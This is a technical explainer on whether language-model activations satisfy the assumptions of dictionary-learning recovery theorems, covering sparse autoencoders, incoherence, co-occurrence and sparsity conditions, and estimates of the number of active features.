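# Whether language-model activations satisfy the assumptions of provable dictionary learning

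## What is dictionary learning, and why is it applied to language models?

Dictionary learning is a set of methods for reconstructing a long, unknown list of building blocks from data alone, assuming that each data point is a sum of a few of them. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the idea to photographs of natural scenes, and the building blocks they found resembled the small striped patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

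From 2012 onward, theorists proved that certain algorithms recover the true dictionary if the data meet stated conditions. Since 2023, researchers have applied a fast, related method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the internal states of language models, hoping to recover a true dictionary there too. Nobody designed language models to meet those conditions, which raises the questions of whether their internal states do and how much it matters if they don't.

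### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of n numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In large models, n is typically in the thousands. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. An embedding model produces a single vector for a whole text, which is also called an activation here.

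To understand, monitor or steer a model from the inside, people have to interpret these vectors, and the individual numbers are hard to interpret on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer model and found a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

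Directions that span many neurons are often easier to interpret than single neurons. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this hypothesis. In the strong version, every concept is represented this way, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. In the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way. Dictionary learning needs something close to the strong version, but the evidence collected there supports the weak one. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But there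 are counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange around a circle in a plane.

The dictionary also needs to allow for many directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more than n concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks get around this limit through *superposition*, by storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that overlap. Because of the overlap, a reading along one direction also picks up some of the other features. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Training did produce such arrangements in the paper's small artificial networks, but superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can respond to several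 unrelated things for other reasons, such as random starting weights that happened to put several features on it.

### The generative model

Put together, the two hypotheses give the model that dictionary-learning theorists had been studying all along:

y = Ax + noise

Here y is an activation and the matrix A is the dictionary. The m columns of A (usually m > n) are unit vectors called *atoms*. The vector x holds m coefficients, of which only k are nonzero for a given sample. The atoms with nonzero coefficients are active, and the set of active atoms is the *support*.

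A toy case with n = 4 and m = 5 shows the moving parts. Let the first four atoms a₁ to a₄ point along the four coordinate axes, and let a₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). Suppose a₁ means "tennis" and a₅ means "championship match", and a headline about a Wimbledon final activates the first with coefficient 3 and the second with coefficient 2. Leaving out the noise,

y = 3a₁ + 2a₅ = (3, 0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 1, 1).

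All four neurons are active although only two concepts are present. Someone who knows A can easily pick out the sparse explanation, because every other way of writing (4, 1, 1, 1) with these five atoms uses at least four of them. Measuring y along each atom instead gives 3.5 for a₅, whose true coefficient is 2, and 1 for a₂, which is absent. These errors are called interference, and they come from the overlap between a₅ and the other atoms (a cosine of 0.5).

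In dictionary learning, the observer has many samples of y but knows neither A nor x. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) states the goal as recovering A up to the order and sign of its columns, since flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficient together leaves y unchanged. Recovery relies on x being sparse. The paper points out that if every coefficient were active and Gaussian, even unlimited data would determine A only up to a rotation.

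### Sparse autoencoders

Classical algorithms start with a guessed dictionary, then alternate between solving an optimisation problem for each sample's coefficients and using those coefficients to improve the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these but chose a cruder method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it can handle very large datasets (they used 8 billion activations). They also worried that a powerful iterative solver might extract features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE does about as much computation as one of the model's own layers.

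An SAE is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are *latents*, and it has two halves:

z = σ(W(y − b) + c)  (encoder)

ŷ = Dz + b  (decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation y by a matrix W, adds a bias c, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The resulting vector z contains the SAE's estimates of the coefficients. The decoder computes the reconstruction ŷ by summing the columns of D, the SAE's candidate atoms, weighted by z. Training adjusts all the weights to make the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖² small over billions of samples while keeping few latents active.

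In the toy case, an SAE could have the five atoms as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with b = 0, every entry of c equal to −1, and σ the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings (4, 1, 1, 1, 3.5) then become z = (3, 0, 0, 0, 2.5). The support is right because the bias removes the false readings for a₂, a₃ and a₄, but the strength of a₅ is 2.5 instead of 2, so the reconstruction is (4.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25). A solver working on this one sample would have found the correct strengths, 3 and 2. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term *amortization gap* for how much worse a single encoder pass does than solving each sample properly.

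Designs differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design adds an L1 penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the latents' values. This pushes weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones. For a single atom with true coefficient 3, minimising (3 − z)² + λz gives z = 3 − λ/2, so the estimate is always too low. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each sample and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number per sample across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

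The people training the SAE choose the average number of active latents, called L0. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, while the L1 and JumpReLU designs set it through λ, the weight on their penalty. In the toy case, TopK picks the right two atoms when set to 2, but when set to 3 it has to activate an atom that isn't present. The people training the SAE also choose the total number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million on GPT-4.

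### Existence, identifiability and recovery

The statement that an SAE has found a model's features combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The first assumption is that a true dictionary exists. Successfully training an SAE does not show this, because an SAE will return some dictionary for any data. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint of the former. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) postulates atoms and proves that, under suitable conditions, no other dictionary is as economical. The paper notes that this theorem does not show that the atoms exist, and argues for their existence by testing predictions derived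 from the postulate.

Even if the atoms exist, the data may not be enough to identify them. This is the problem of *identifiability*. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. As long as the two always appear together, the single word "sidewalktree" describes the view as well as two words would. If a tree then appears alone, the person has to say something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk", and separate words work better. Similarly, if two atoms are active on exactly the same samples, no algorithm can separate them using those samples alone.

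The last question is *algorithmic recovery*, or whether a particular method can find the dictionary that the data determine, given a realistic amount of data and computing time. Recovery can fail even when the data determine a dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports experiments with known ground truth in which SAE decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a proper sample-by-sample solver did not help, so the problem was the learned dictionary. A classical dictionary-learning algorithm did better on problems with up to about 1,000 underlying features, which suggests that the correct dictionary was recoverable from the data in at least those cases.

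### What follows when a condition fails

The recovery theorems all state that if the data meet certain conditions, a given algorithm returns the true dictionary or something close to it. These conditions are sufficient, and if one fails, the algorithm may still recover the dictionary but is no longer guaranteed to. Arora and colleagues remark that the popular heuristics of the time often work in practice, even though nobody had a proof for them. They also prove a second theorem that assumes less about how the coefficients arise but tolerates fewer active atoms, so data that violate the first theorem's conditions can still satisfy those of the second.

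Other failures make recovery impossible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Three directions in a plane, spaced evenly at 120 degrees, are as far apart as possible, but they sum to zero. An activation with all three present at equal strength is therefore identical to an activation with none, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

A mismatch between the theory's assumptions and language models could therefore be harmless, because the proof relies on a condition that recovery doesn't need. It could also make recovery impossible for every method. Or the data could still determine the correct dictionary, but SAEs in particular would tend to learn a different one. Finding out which is the case requires an argument or an experiment for each condition. Shi and colleagues note that applying a guarantee to real activations requires either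 that the assumptions hold or a further result showing that the theorem still holds when they are violated.

### Latents are not atoms

The conditions are hard to check because nobody can observe or count a language model's atoms. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and point out that researchers can compare an SAE with a known dictionary only on synthetic data. For real models, most of the evidence is statistics about latents, and those statistics depend on the SAE's training as well as on the language model.

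The number of active latents, L0, does not measure k, because whoever trains the SAE chooses it. Coefficient sizes are also unreliable, because the L1 penalty shrinks them. Firing rates and co-occurrences are suspect too, since a latent for a specific feature can take over the direction of a more general feature that it implies (*feature absorption*). The general latent then does not activate on samples where the general concept is present. Angles between decoder directions depend on the number of latents, because a broad latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE (*feature splitting*). Some latents are also *dead*, meaning they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without precautions, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Dead latents are a training problem, so they are weak evidence of how rare the underlying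 atoms are.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per sample could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction and size. Latents that look meaningful to a human reader are not enough evidence of structure either, since SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

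Training the SAE again from a different random seed provides a check that doesn't require access to the true atoms. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement between runs *statistical identifiability* and agreement with an unobserved ground truth *structural identifiability*. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) explains that only the first can be measured for SAEs on real models, and treats it as a prerequisite for the second. If two runs on the same activations return clearly different dictionaries, at most one of them is the true one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs minimise the same loss and could settle on the same wrong dictionary.

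## What do the recovery theorems assume?

The recovery theorems assume that a random process generates the samples as y = Ax. They make assumptions about how the atoms lie relative to each other, how many are active in a sample, which ones tend to be active together, and how strongly each is active. Some theorems also assume that the algorithm starts from a roughly correct dictionary.

Most of the bounds are asymptotic. k = O(√n) means that k stays below some fixed multiple of √n as the problem grows, and k = Θ(√n) means that it stays between two fixed multiples. The papers rarely give these multiples, and the constants they do give can be extremely strict. *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (Chatterji and Bartlett, 2017) requires every entry of every atom to be at most 1/(2000M²k) in size, where M > 1 bounds the coefficients. A unit vector with n entries has at least one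 of size 1/√n or more, so even k = 2 would need n above 16 million. Such constants don't show where recovery stops working, so the useful comparison with a language model is how the bounds scale with n and m.

### The conditions of the 2014 theorem

The main theorem of Arora and colleagues (2014) covers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Its one condition on the dictionary is *incoherence*, which requires any two different atoms to have an inner product of at most μ/√n in absolute value. Because atoms have unit length, this bounds the cosine between them. In the toy dictionary with n = 4 and a largest cosine of 0.5, μ is 1. Arora and colleagues call a dictionary incoherent if μ grows no faster than log n, and even a set of n¹⁰⁰ random directions almost always qualifies.

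The coefficients have to come from a class of distributions that the paper calls Γ:

- Each atom is active with probability Θ(k/m).
- An active coefficient has mean zero and a magnitude between 1 and a constant C.
- Given the support, the coefficients are independent of each other.

The support must also have bounded joint moments. For any three atoms, the probability that all three are active is at most a constant times the product of their separate probabilities. A random subset of k atoms satisfies this.

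Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers the dictionary to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, as long as

k ≤ c · min(m^(2/5), √n/(μ log n))

for some constant c. If the bound on joint probabilities also holds for larger groups of atoms, the exponent 2/5 rises towards 1/2, but the running time grows.

### Testing whether two samples share an atom

Dictionary learning is circular, because finding the coefficients requires the dictionary and finding the dictionary requires the coefficients. The 2014 algorithm gets around this by working out which samples have an atom in common before it knows any of the atoms. It does so with inner products. For two samples y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ with supports S and S′,

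⟨y, y′⟩ = Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S′} x_i x′_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩.

If the samples share exactly one atom, one term in the sum has magnitude at least 1, because an atom's inner product with itself is 1 and active coefficients have magnitude at least 1. Every other term is multiplied by the inner product of two different atoms, which is at most μ/√n in magnitude by incoherence. The algorithm therefore treats two samples as sharing an atom if |⟨y, y′⟩| is greater than 1/2.

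The small terms could still add up. Suppose each sample has k = 8 atoms, every coefficient is +1 or −1, and no two atoms have a cosine above 0.03 in absolute value. Two samples with no atom in common then have 64 small terms. If these all had the same sign and the maximum size, they would add up to 1.92, and the test would give a false positive. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum typically has a size of at most √64 × 0.03 = 0.24.

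In the worst case, the terms sum to k²μ/√n, which stays below 1/2 only for k up to about n^(1/4)/√μ. With random signs, the sum is typically about kμ/√n, and k can go up to about √n/(μ log n). The second calculation relies on the coefficients being independent with mean zero. If all coefficients were positive, the proof would lose this cancellation, but the test might still work. For example, in a dictionary of random directions, the cosines vary in sign, so the terms would cancel anyway.

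The test also depends on the minimum strength. If the shared atom had a coefficient of 0.3 in both samples, it would contribute only 0.09 and the test would miss it. The test can also miss a pair that shares two atoms, because their contributions may cancel. The proof still holds if the test misses some pairs, but not if it produces many false alarms.

### From shared atoms to the dictionary

The algorithm next draws a graph that links every pair of samples passing the test. The samples containing a given atom form a cluster in this graph, but each sample belongs to up to k clusters, so the clusters overlap. A headline about a tennis match called off because of rain might be linked to one sample through tennis and to another through rain.

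To test whether three samples share an atom, the algorithm counts how many other samples are linked to all three. If they do share an atom, a random further sample is linked to all three with probability at least k/2m, mostly because it contains the same atom. If they don't, the further sample usually has to overlap with each of the three supports separately. Each overlap has a probability of about k²/m, so all three together have a probability of about k⁶/m³. The algorithm can distinguish the two cases when k⁶/m³ is much smaller than k/m, or equivalently when k is well below m^(2/5), which explains the exponent in the theorem.

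This step also depends on the joint probabilities. If some atoms nearly always appear together, a random sample will overlap with all three supports at a rate much higher than k⁶/m³, and the count becomes unreliable. The algorithm also uses a single cutoff for the count, based on the shared frequency k/m, so a much rarer atom might never get a cluster.

Once the algorithm has the cluster for an atom, it separates the samples where that atom's coefficient is positive from those where it is negative, and averages the larger group. The other atoms average out because their coefficients have mean zero, which leaves the direction of the shared atom. The paper also describes a version that takes the direction of greatest variance within the cluster. This version doesn't need a zero mean, but it leaves an error of around max(μk/√n, √(k/m)) that more data can't remove. The mean seems to matter outside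 the proof too, since K-SVD, a popular dictionary-learning heuristic, did worse in the paper's experiments when active coefficients had a nonzero mean.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently developed an algorithm based on the same kind of graph. They assume uniformly random supports and use the worst-case bound on the inner product, so k can be at most about n^(1/4). It must also stay below about m^(1/4) for the error to shrink as the problem grows. The largest permitted k is proportional to the smallest coefficient magnitude divided by the largest. If the strongest coefficients are ten times as large as the weakest, the limit on k is a tenth of what it would be if they were all equal. They prove exact recovery only for coefficients of ±1.

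### Trading sparsity for weaker assumptions

The second theorem in the 2014 paper applies to a broader class of distributions, called D. Coefficients no longer need a zero mean, and they can depend on each other. Two atoms can be active together up to n^ε times as often as they would be if they were independent:

Pr[i and j active] ≤ n^ε · Pr[i active] · Pr[j active].

For three atoms, the corresponding factor must grow more slowly than n^(1/4). Coefficient magnitudes must still lie between 1 and C, though an appendix sketches how to allow smaller coefficients if they are not too often close to zero.

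The price is a lower limit on k:

k ≤ c · min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4 − ε/2)/√μ).

The recovered atoms are also only approximate, with an error of O(k√μ/n^(1/4 − ε/2)). The proof works because, when k is this small, the inner-product test is reliable even if every small term has the same sign. Only the clustering step still needs randomness, and the requirement is fairly weak. Two supports must overlap in two or more atoms much less often than they overlap in exactly one.

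Allowing atoms to appear together more often lowers the limit on k. For n = 4,096, ignoring the constants, the limit is 8 when ε = 0. When ε = 0.1, atoms can appear together 2.3 times as often as independent ones would, and the limit falls to about 5. When ε = 0.5, they can appear together 64 times as often, but the limit is 1.

That is not enough to cover an atom that always appears with another, as "Wimbledon" might with "tennis". The two appear together 1/Pr[tennis] times as often as they would if they were independent, which is about m/k if all atoms are similarly common. When m is at least n and k is at most n^(1/4), this factor is at least n^(3/4), or 512 in the example. So neither of the 2014 theorems covers cases where one atom always implies another.

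### Improving a rough dictionary

Simple heuristics that alternate between estimating coefficients and updating the dictionary were faster in practice than the algorithms with guarantees, needed less data and gave better solutions. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, set out to explain why. They proved that several alternating methods work when the data meet these conditions:

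- The support S has at most k atoms, with Pr[i ∈ S] = Θ(k/m) and Pr[i, j ∈ S] = Θ(k²/m²).
- Active coefficients have mean zero, variance one and a magnitude of at least some constant C ≤ 1. Given the support, they are pairwise independent, and very large values are rare.
- Any noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates.
- The dictionary is incoherent, m = O(n), and the spectral norm ‖A‖ is O(√(m/n)).
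- k is at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n).

For a unit vector u, the sum of ⟨a_i, u⟩² over all atoms measures how crowded that direction is. The average of this sum over all directions is m/n, and its maximum is ‖A‖², the squared spectral norm. The spectral norm condition therefore prevents any direction from being much more crowded than average. Incoherence alone doesn't guarantee this. If every atom has a cosine of n^(−1/4) with one common direction and is otherwise random, the shared component adds only about 1/√n to the cosine between any two atoms, but the sum along the common direction is m/√n, which is √n times the average.

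The theorem also requires a starting dictionary. After reordering and sign changes, each of its columns must be within δ of the corresponding true atom, where δ is at most a small constant divided by log n. The spectral norm of the difference between the starting dictionary and A must also be at most 2‖A‖.

Each round first estimates the coefficients with one matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, as in an SAE encoder. The inner product of a sample with an estimated atom is close to the true coefficient plus interference from the other active atoms. Incoherence and the good starting point keep this interference small enough that the threshold almost always gives the correct support and signs. The proof of this step holds for any fixed support and uses only the randomness of the coefficients, so it doesn't depend on which atoms tend to appear together.

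Co-occurrence matters in the next step, which updates the dictionary. The algorithm moves each column in a direction that depends on the reconstruction error and on the signs of the coefficients. Let b_j be the current estimate of atom a_j. On average, b_i moves towards a_i, apart from an error of

Σ_{j≠i} (Pr[i, j ∈ S] / Pr[i ∈ S]) ⟨b_j, a_i⟩ b_j.

The fraction is the probability that atom j is active when atom i is, and the assumptions make it O(k/m). The spectral-norm condition limits the sum of the terms, which contributes a factor of O(m/n). The total error is therefore O(k/n), which is small when k is much smaller than n.

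If atom i always came with atom j, this fraction would be 1 and the bound would be useless. The actual error from that pair might still be small, because the fraction is multiplied by the overlap ⟨b_j, a_i⟩. A few strongly dependent pairs could therefore break the proof without making the algorithm much less accurate, provided the other conditions held. The error calculation also needs only an upper limit on how often atoms appear together. Two atoms that never appear together violate Pr[i, j ∈ S] = Θ(k²/m²) as written, but they add nothing to this error.

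The distance to the true atoms shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches O(√(k/n)), and a modified update makes it negligible. To find a good enough starting dictionary, the paper uses pairs of samples to identify the atoms they share. Practitioners usually start from random columns or data samples instead. The paper notes that this often works, but its authors don't know how to analyse it.

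### Other ways to state the conditions

*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2014) assumes *restricted isometry* instead of incoherence. The length of any combination of up to 2k atoms must be within about 10% of the length of its coefficient vector. The limit is 2k because the difference between two k-sparse explanations can involve up to 2k atoms. If two different explanations gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave nonzero coefficients whose combination of atoms has length zero, which restricted isometry rules out.

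Restricted isometry is strictly weaker than incoherence at the relevant sparsity, so a dictionary with a few fairly similar atoms can satisfy it. This theorem also requires no minimum coefficient strength, because the algorithm lowers its threshold as its estimate of the dictionary improves. Its other assumptions are stricter, requiring uniformly random supports, k of at most about n^(1/6), and each starting column to be within 1/(2592k²) of the true atom.

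Chatterji and Bartlett keep incoherence but replace the spectral-norm condition with their limit on individual entries, which prevents any atom from relying heavily on a single neuron. This lets the number of atoms grow as any polynomial in n, with k up to order √n. They originally claimed convergence from a random start, but withdrew that claim in an erratum and added the assumption that the starting dictionary is close to the true one.

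*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) is the earliest of these results and makes the strongest assumptions about the coefficients. It assumes that every atom is active independently with the same probability, that its coefficient is distributed symmetrically around zero, and that there is no noise. The dictionary must be square (m = n) and invertible, but its atoms can otherwise be arbitrarily similar.

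The proof uses the rows of the coefficient matrix X, each of which holds one atom's coefficients across all samples. Because the dictionary A is invertible, each row of X is a linear combination of the rows of the data matrix Y. Mixing two sparse rows of X almost always gives a denser one, so the rows of X are the sparsest such combinations, and a search for sparse combinations can find them. This argument doesn't apply to overcomplete dictionaries, which have more columns than rows and therefore no inverse.

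Spielman and colleagues also show that the dictionary is identifiable from about n log n samples, even when a constant fraction of the atoms is active in each sample. Their algorithm, however, works only when the number of active atoms per sample, k, is at most about √n, and algorithms of this style fail once k passes about √(n log n).

*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) gives an algorithm that allows k well beyond √n. It runs in polynomial time for k up to n^(1−δ), for any δ > 0, when m is proportional to n. It requires only a bound on the spectral norm, not incoherence. But it recovers atoms only to within a chosen constant accuracy, and its running time grows very quickly as that accuracy improves. Arora et al. (2015) point out that reaching an error of 1/k, which most applications need, would take exponential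 time.

In place of a fixed number of active atoms, Barak and colleagues restrict the moments of the coefficients. For some even number d, they scale each coefficient so that E[x_i^d] = 1, and then require

E[x_i^(d/2) x_j^(d/2)] ≤ τ

for every pair of atoms, where τ is much smaller than 1 and roughly corresponds to the fraction of atoms active in a sample. They also require the average of a product of coefficients to be zero whenever some coefficient appears an odd number of times, as in x_i x_j.

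Their paper includes a trick for data whose coefficients are not centred on zero. Subtracting one sample from another gives y − y′ = A(x − x′), and the new coefficients are symmetric around zero. The difference has up to twice as many active atoms as a single sample, and more noise. This trick could help with language models, where a feature might only ever have positive strength. But it doesn't remove correlations, because the average product of two of the new coefficients is 2·Cov(x_i, x_j), which is zero only if the original coefficients were uncorrelated.

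### Do the atoms have to be independent?

Among the theorems above, only the one by Spielman and colleagues fully assumes that features occur independently. The two by Agarwal and co-authors come close by requiring uniformly random supports, and Chatterji and Bartlett require every pair of atoms to appear together equally often. People often summarize these results as requiring independence. Arora and colleagues may encourage this reading in their 2015 paper, where they tell casual readers in a footnote to imagine independent coordinates.

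The other theorems only limit the dependence between active atoms. Arora and colleagues contrast their 2014 result with independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. That method's guarantees require the probability that any three atoms are active together to equal the product of their separate probabilities, or any four if the dictionary is overcomplete. The 2014 theorem only requires the joint probability to be at most a constant multiple of the product. It does require the coefficients to be independent once the support is fixed, but class D drops that requirement too.

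The condition in Barak and colleagues measures dependence differently. If each atom has a fixed magnitude when active, the condition reduces to

Pr[i and j active] ≤ τ · √(Pr[i active] · Pr[j active]).

Dividing by the square root gives the cosine similarity between the two atoms' on–off patterns. Even a strict implication can satisfy this condition if the specific atom is much rarer than the general one. If "tennis" is always active when "Wimbledon" is, but "Wimbledon" is 10,000 times rarer, the similarity is √(1/10,000) = 0.01. The remaining moment conditions, including the one on signs, would still have to hold.

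Two atoms that are always active together, like the tree and the sidewalk, have a similarity of 1, so they violate the condition. Barak and colleagues add that if the two atoms' coefficients are independent standard Gaussians, the samples determine only the plane that the atoms span.

### From assumptions to measurements

The table lists the main assumptions and what researchers could measure to check them. Most of these measurements use SAE latents as stand-ins for atoms, so SAE training can distort the results.

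| Assumption | Role in the proof | Measurable quantity in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Few active atoms: k up to about √n, or n^(1/4) under weaker conditions | Keeps interference smaller than the signal from a shared or active atom | Estimates of how many features an activation contains; L0 alone is not enough, because it is a training choice |
| Similar frequencies: Pr[i ∈ S] = Θ(k/m) | Gives every atom enough samples to form a cluster or guide an update | How often each latent is active |
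| Limited co-occurrence | Lets the algorithm tell apart samples that share one atom from those that share several; keeps update errors small | How often two or three latents are active together, compared with the product of their separate rates |
| Mean-zero coefficients, independent given the support | Makes interference cancel and other atoms average out | Signs and means of feature strengths, and correlations between the strengths of co-active latents |
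| Coefficient magnitudes between 1 and C | Puts active atoms above the threshold and stops strong ones from drowning out weak ones | The spread of each latent's nonzero values, and differences in typical strength between latents |
| Incoherence: cosines of at most μ/√n | Keeps different atoms from looking like the same atom | The largest cosines between decoder directions |
| Restricted isometry | Stops two sparse explanations from giving the same activation | How well sets of decoder directions preserve the lengths of sparse coefficient vectors |
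| Spectral norm of O(√(m/n)) | Stops many small overlaps from adding up | The largest singular value of the decoder matrix, compared with √(m/n) |
| Number of atoms m = O(n) | Keeps the total overlap between atoms manageable | Whether the number of distinct, reproducible latents levels off as SAEs get larger |
| Independent Gaussian noise | Leaves inner products and directions of greatest variance nearly unchanged | Whether SAE reconstruction errors have structure or depend on the input |
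| A starting dictionary close to the true one | Makes the estimated supports correct from the first round | The distance between initial decoder directions and the atoms, in synthetic data with a known dictionary |

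## How many features are active at once?

All the recovery theorems require k, the number of active atoms per sample, to be small compared with n. The main theorem of Arora and colleagues (2014) allows at most about √n/(μ log n). Of the other theorems, only the one by Barak and colleagues allows k to exceed about √n. The table below gives the limits with the unknown constants and μ set to 1. Real dictionaries have a larger μ, which lowers the stricter limit further.

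For comparison, the last column gives the L0 of SAEs trained in practice. Nelson and colleagues set it to 40 on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, cite a public SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65. Peng and colleagues used 32 for their smallest SAEs and 128 for their largest, on embedding models with n = 3,072 and n = 4,096. The entry for Gemma-2-2b, a Google model, is a general figure from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which found that most SAEs on the public site Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100.

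| n | Example | √n/ln n | √n | L0 of SAEs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Pythia-160M, GPT-2 | 4 | 28 | 40 and 65 |
| 2,304 | Gemma-2-2b | 6 | 48 | mostly below 100 (open SAEs in general) |
| 4,096 | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 8 | 64 | 32 to 128 |

The L0 values range from half of √n to a little over twice √n, and from 4 to 17 times the stricter limit. But L0 is chosen in training, so comparing language models with the theory requires an estimate of k itself.

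### What happens when L0 is below k

Most SAE papers treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, where fewer active latents are easier to interpret but reconstruct the activation less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with the wrong one learns the wrong directions.

Their main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The most common feature is active in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%. On average, 11 features are active in each sample, and the paper calls this number the true L0. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

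This mixing lowers the training loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true dictionary. Someone comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as most SAE papers do, would reject the SAE with the true dictionary.

For example, suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1. The first is active alone in 40% of samples, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. Suppose also that an SAE can use only one latent per sample. If its latents match the true directions, it misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. If its first latent instead points between the two features (three parts of the first to two parts of the second), the average error drops to 0.15.

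The paper proves a more general version for any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with K latents per sample. Suppose latent i fires in some samples where feature j is active but feature j's latent is not among the top K. Tilting latent i towards feature j by ε lowers the squared error in those samples by about 2ε times the product of the two strengths. In all other samples, the tilt raises the error only by an amount proportional to ε². For small ε the total loss therefore falls, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there.

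This theorem is stricter than the paper's notion of a true L0. Its condition holds if any sample has more than K active features, so a TopK SAE would need K to be at least the *maximum* number of active features in a sample, not just the average. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because it can use more latents on samples with more active features.

The theorem also doesn't fully explain the experiments. Because feature strengths are positive, it always predicts that latents tilt towards the missing feature. But in a smaller toy model with five features, latents mixed in a *negative* amount of features that were negatively correlated with their own, and nothing when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the trained SAEs have a bias vector, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can supply the average of whatever is missing, so latents benefit from mixing in other features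 only when those features are correlated with their own.

The damage from a low L0 is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 2 and raised it gradually to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked.

A high L0 can still prevent an SAE from recovering the right features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAEs on toy models, compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions, which represented 22 of them well. TopK SAEs recovered all 22 at an L0 of 4, but only 23% of them at an L0 of 9 and 11% at 13, even though reconstruction was very accurate. The two higher settings are extreme, because an SAE with more than 8 active latents can reconstruct any 8-dimensional vector without using the right directions.

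### Estimating k from the decoder

If the wrong L0 makes latents mix features, the mixing should be visible in the decoder. Suppose two latents for perpendicular features both pick up some of a third feature, with a cosine of 0.3 to it. Their cosine with each other is then 0.09 instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions and look for the L0 that minimizes this average. In the toy model, the minimum is at the correct L0, 11. It stays near 11 when the 50 features are in only 40 dimensions and so can't all be perpendicular.

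They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On the Llama model, the curve has a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is nearly flat over a long range of L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range, and rises steeply at lower L0. They therefore use the elbow, the point just before the steep rise, which is at an L0 of about 200 in both models. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimate the correct L0 to be 200 to 250.

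As a check, the paper uses sparse probing, which trains classifiers for labelled concepts on just a few latents. Across more than 100 tasks, performance peaked near the elbow. This is good evidence that an L0 far below 200 makes the latents worse. It is weaker evidence that k is 200, because probing measures whether latents match concepts people have labelled, and because the choice of the elbow over the minimum relies on the probing results. The paper recommends the metric mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

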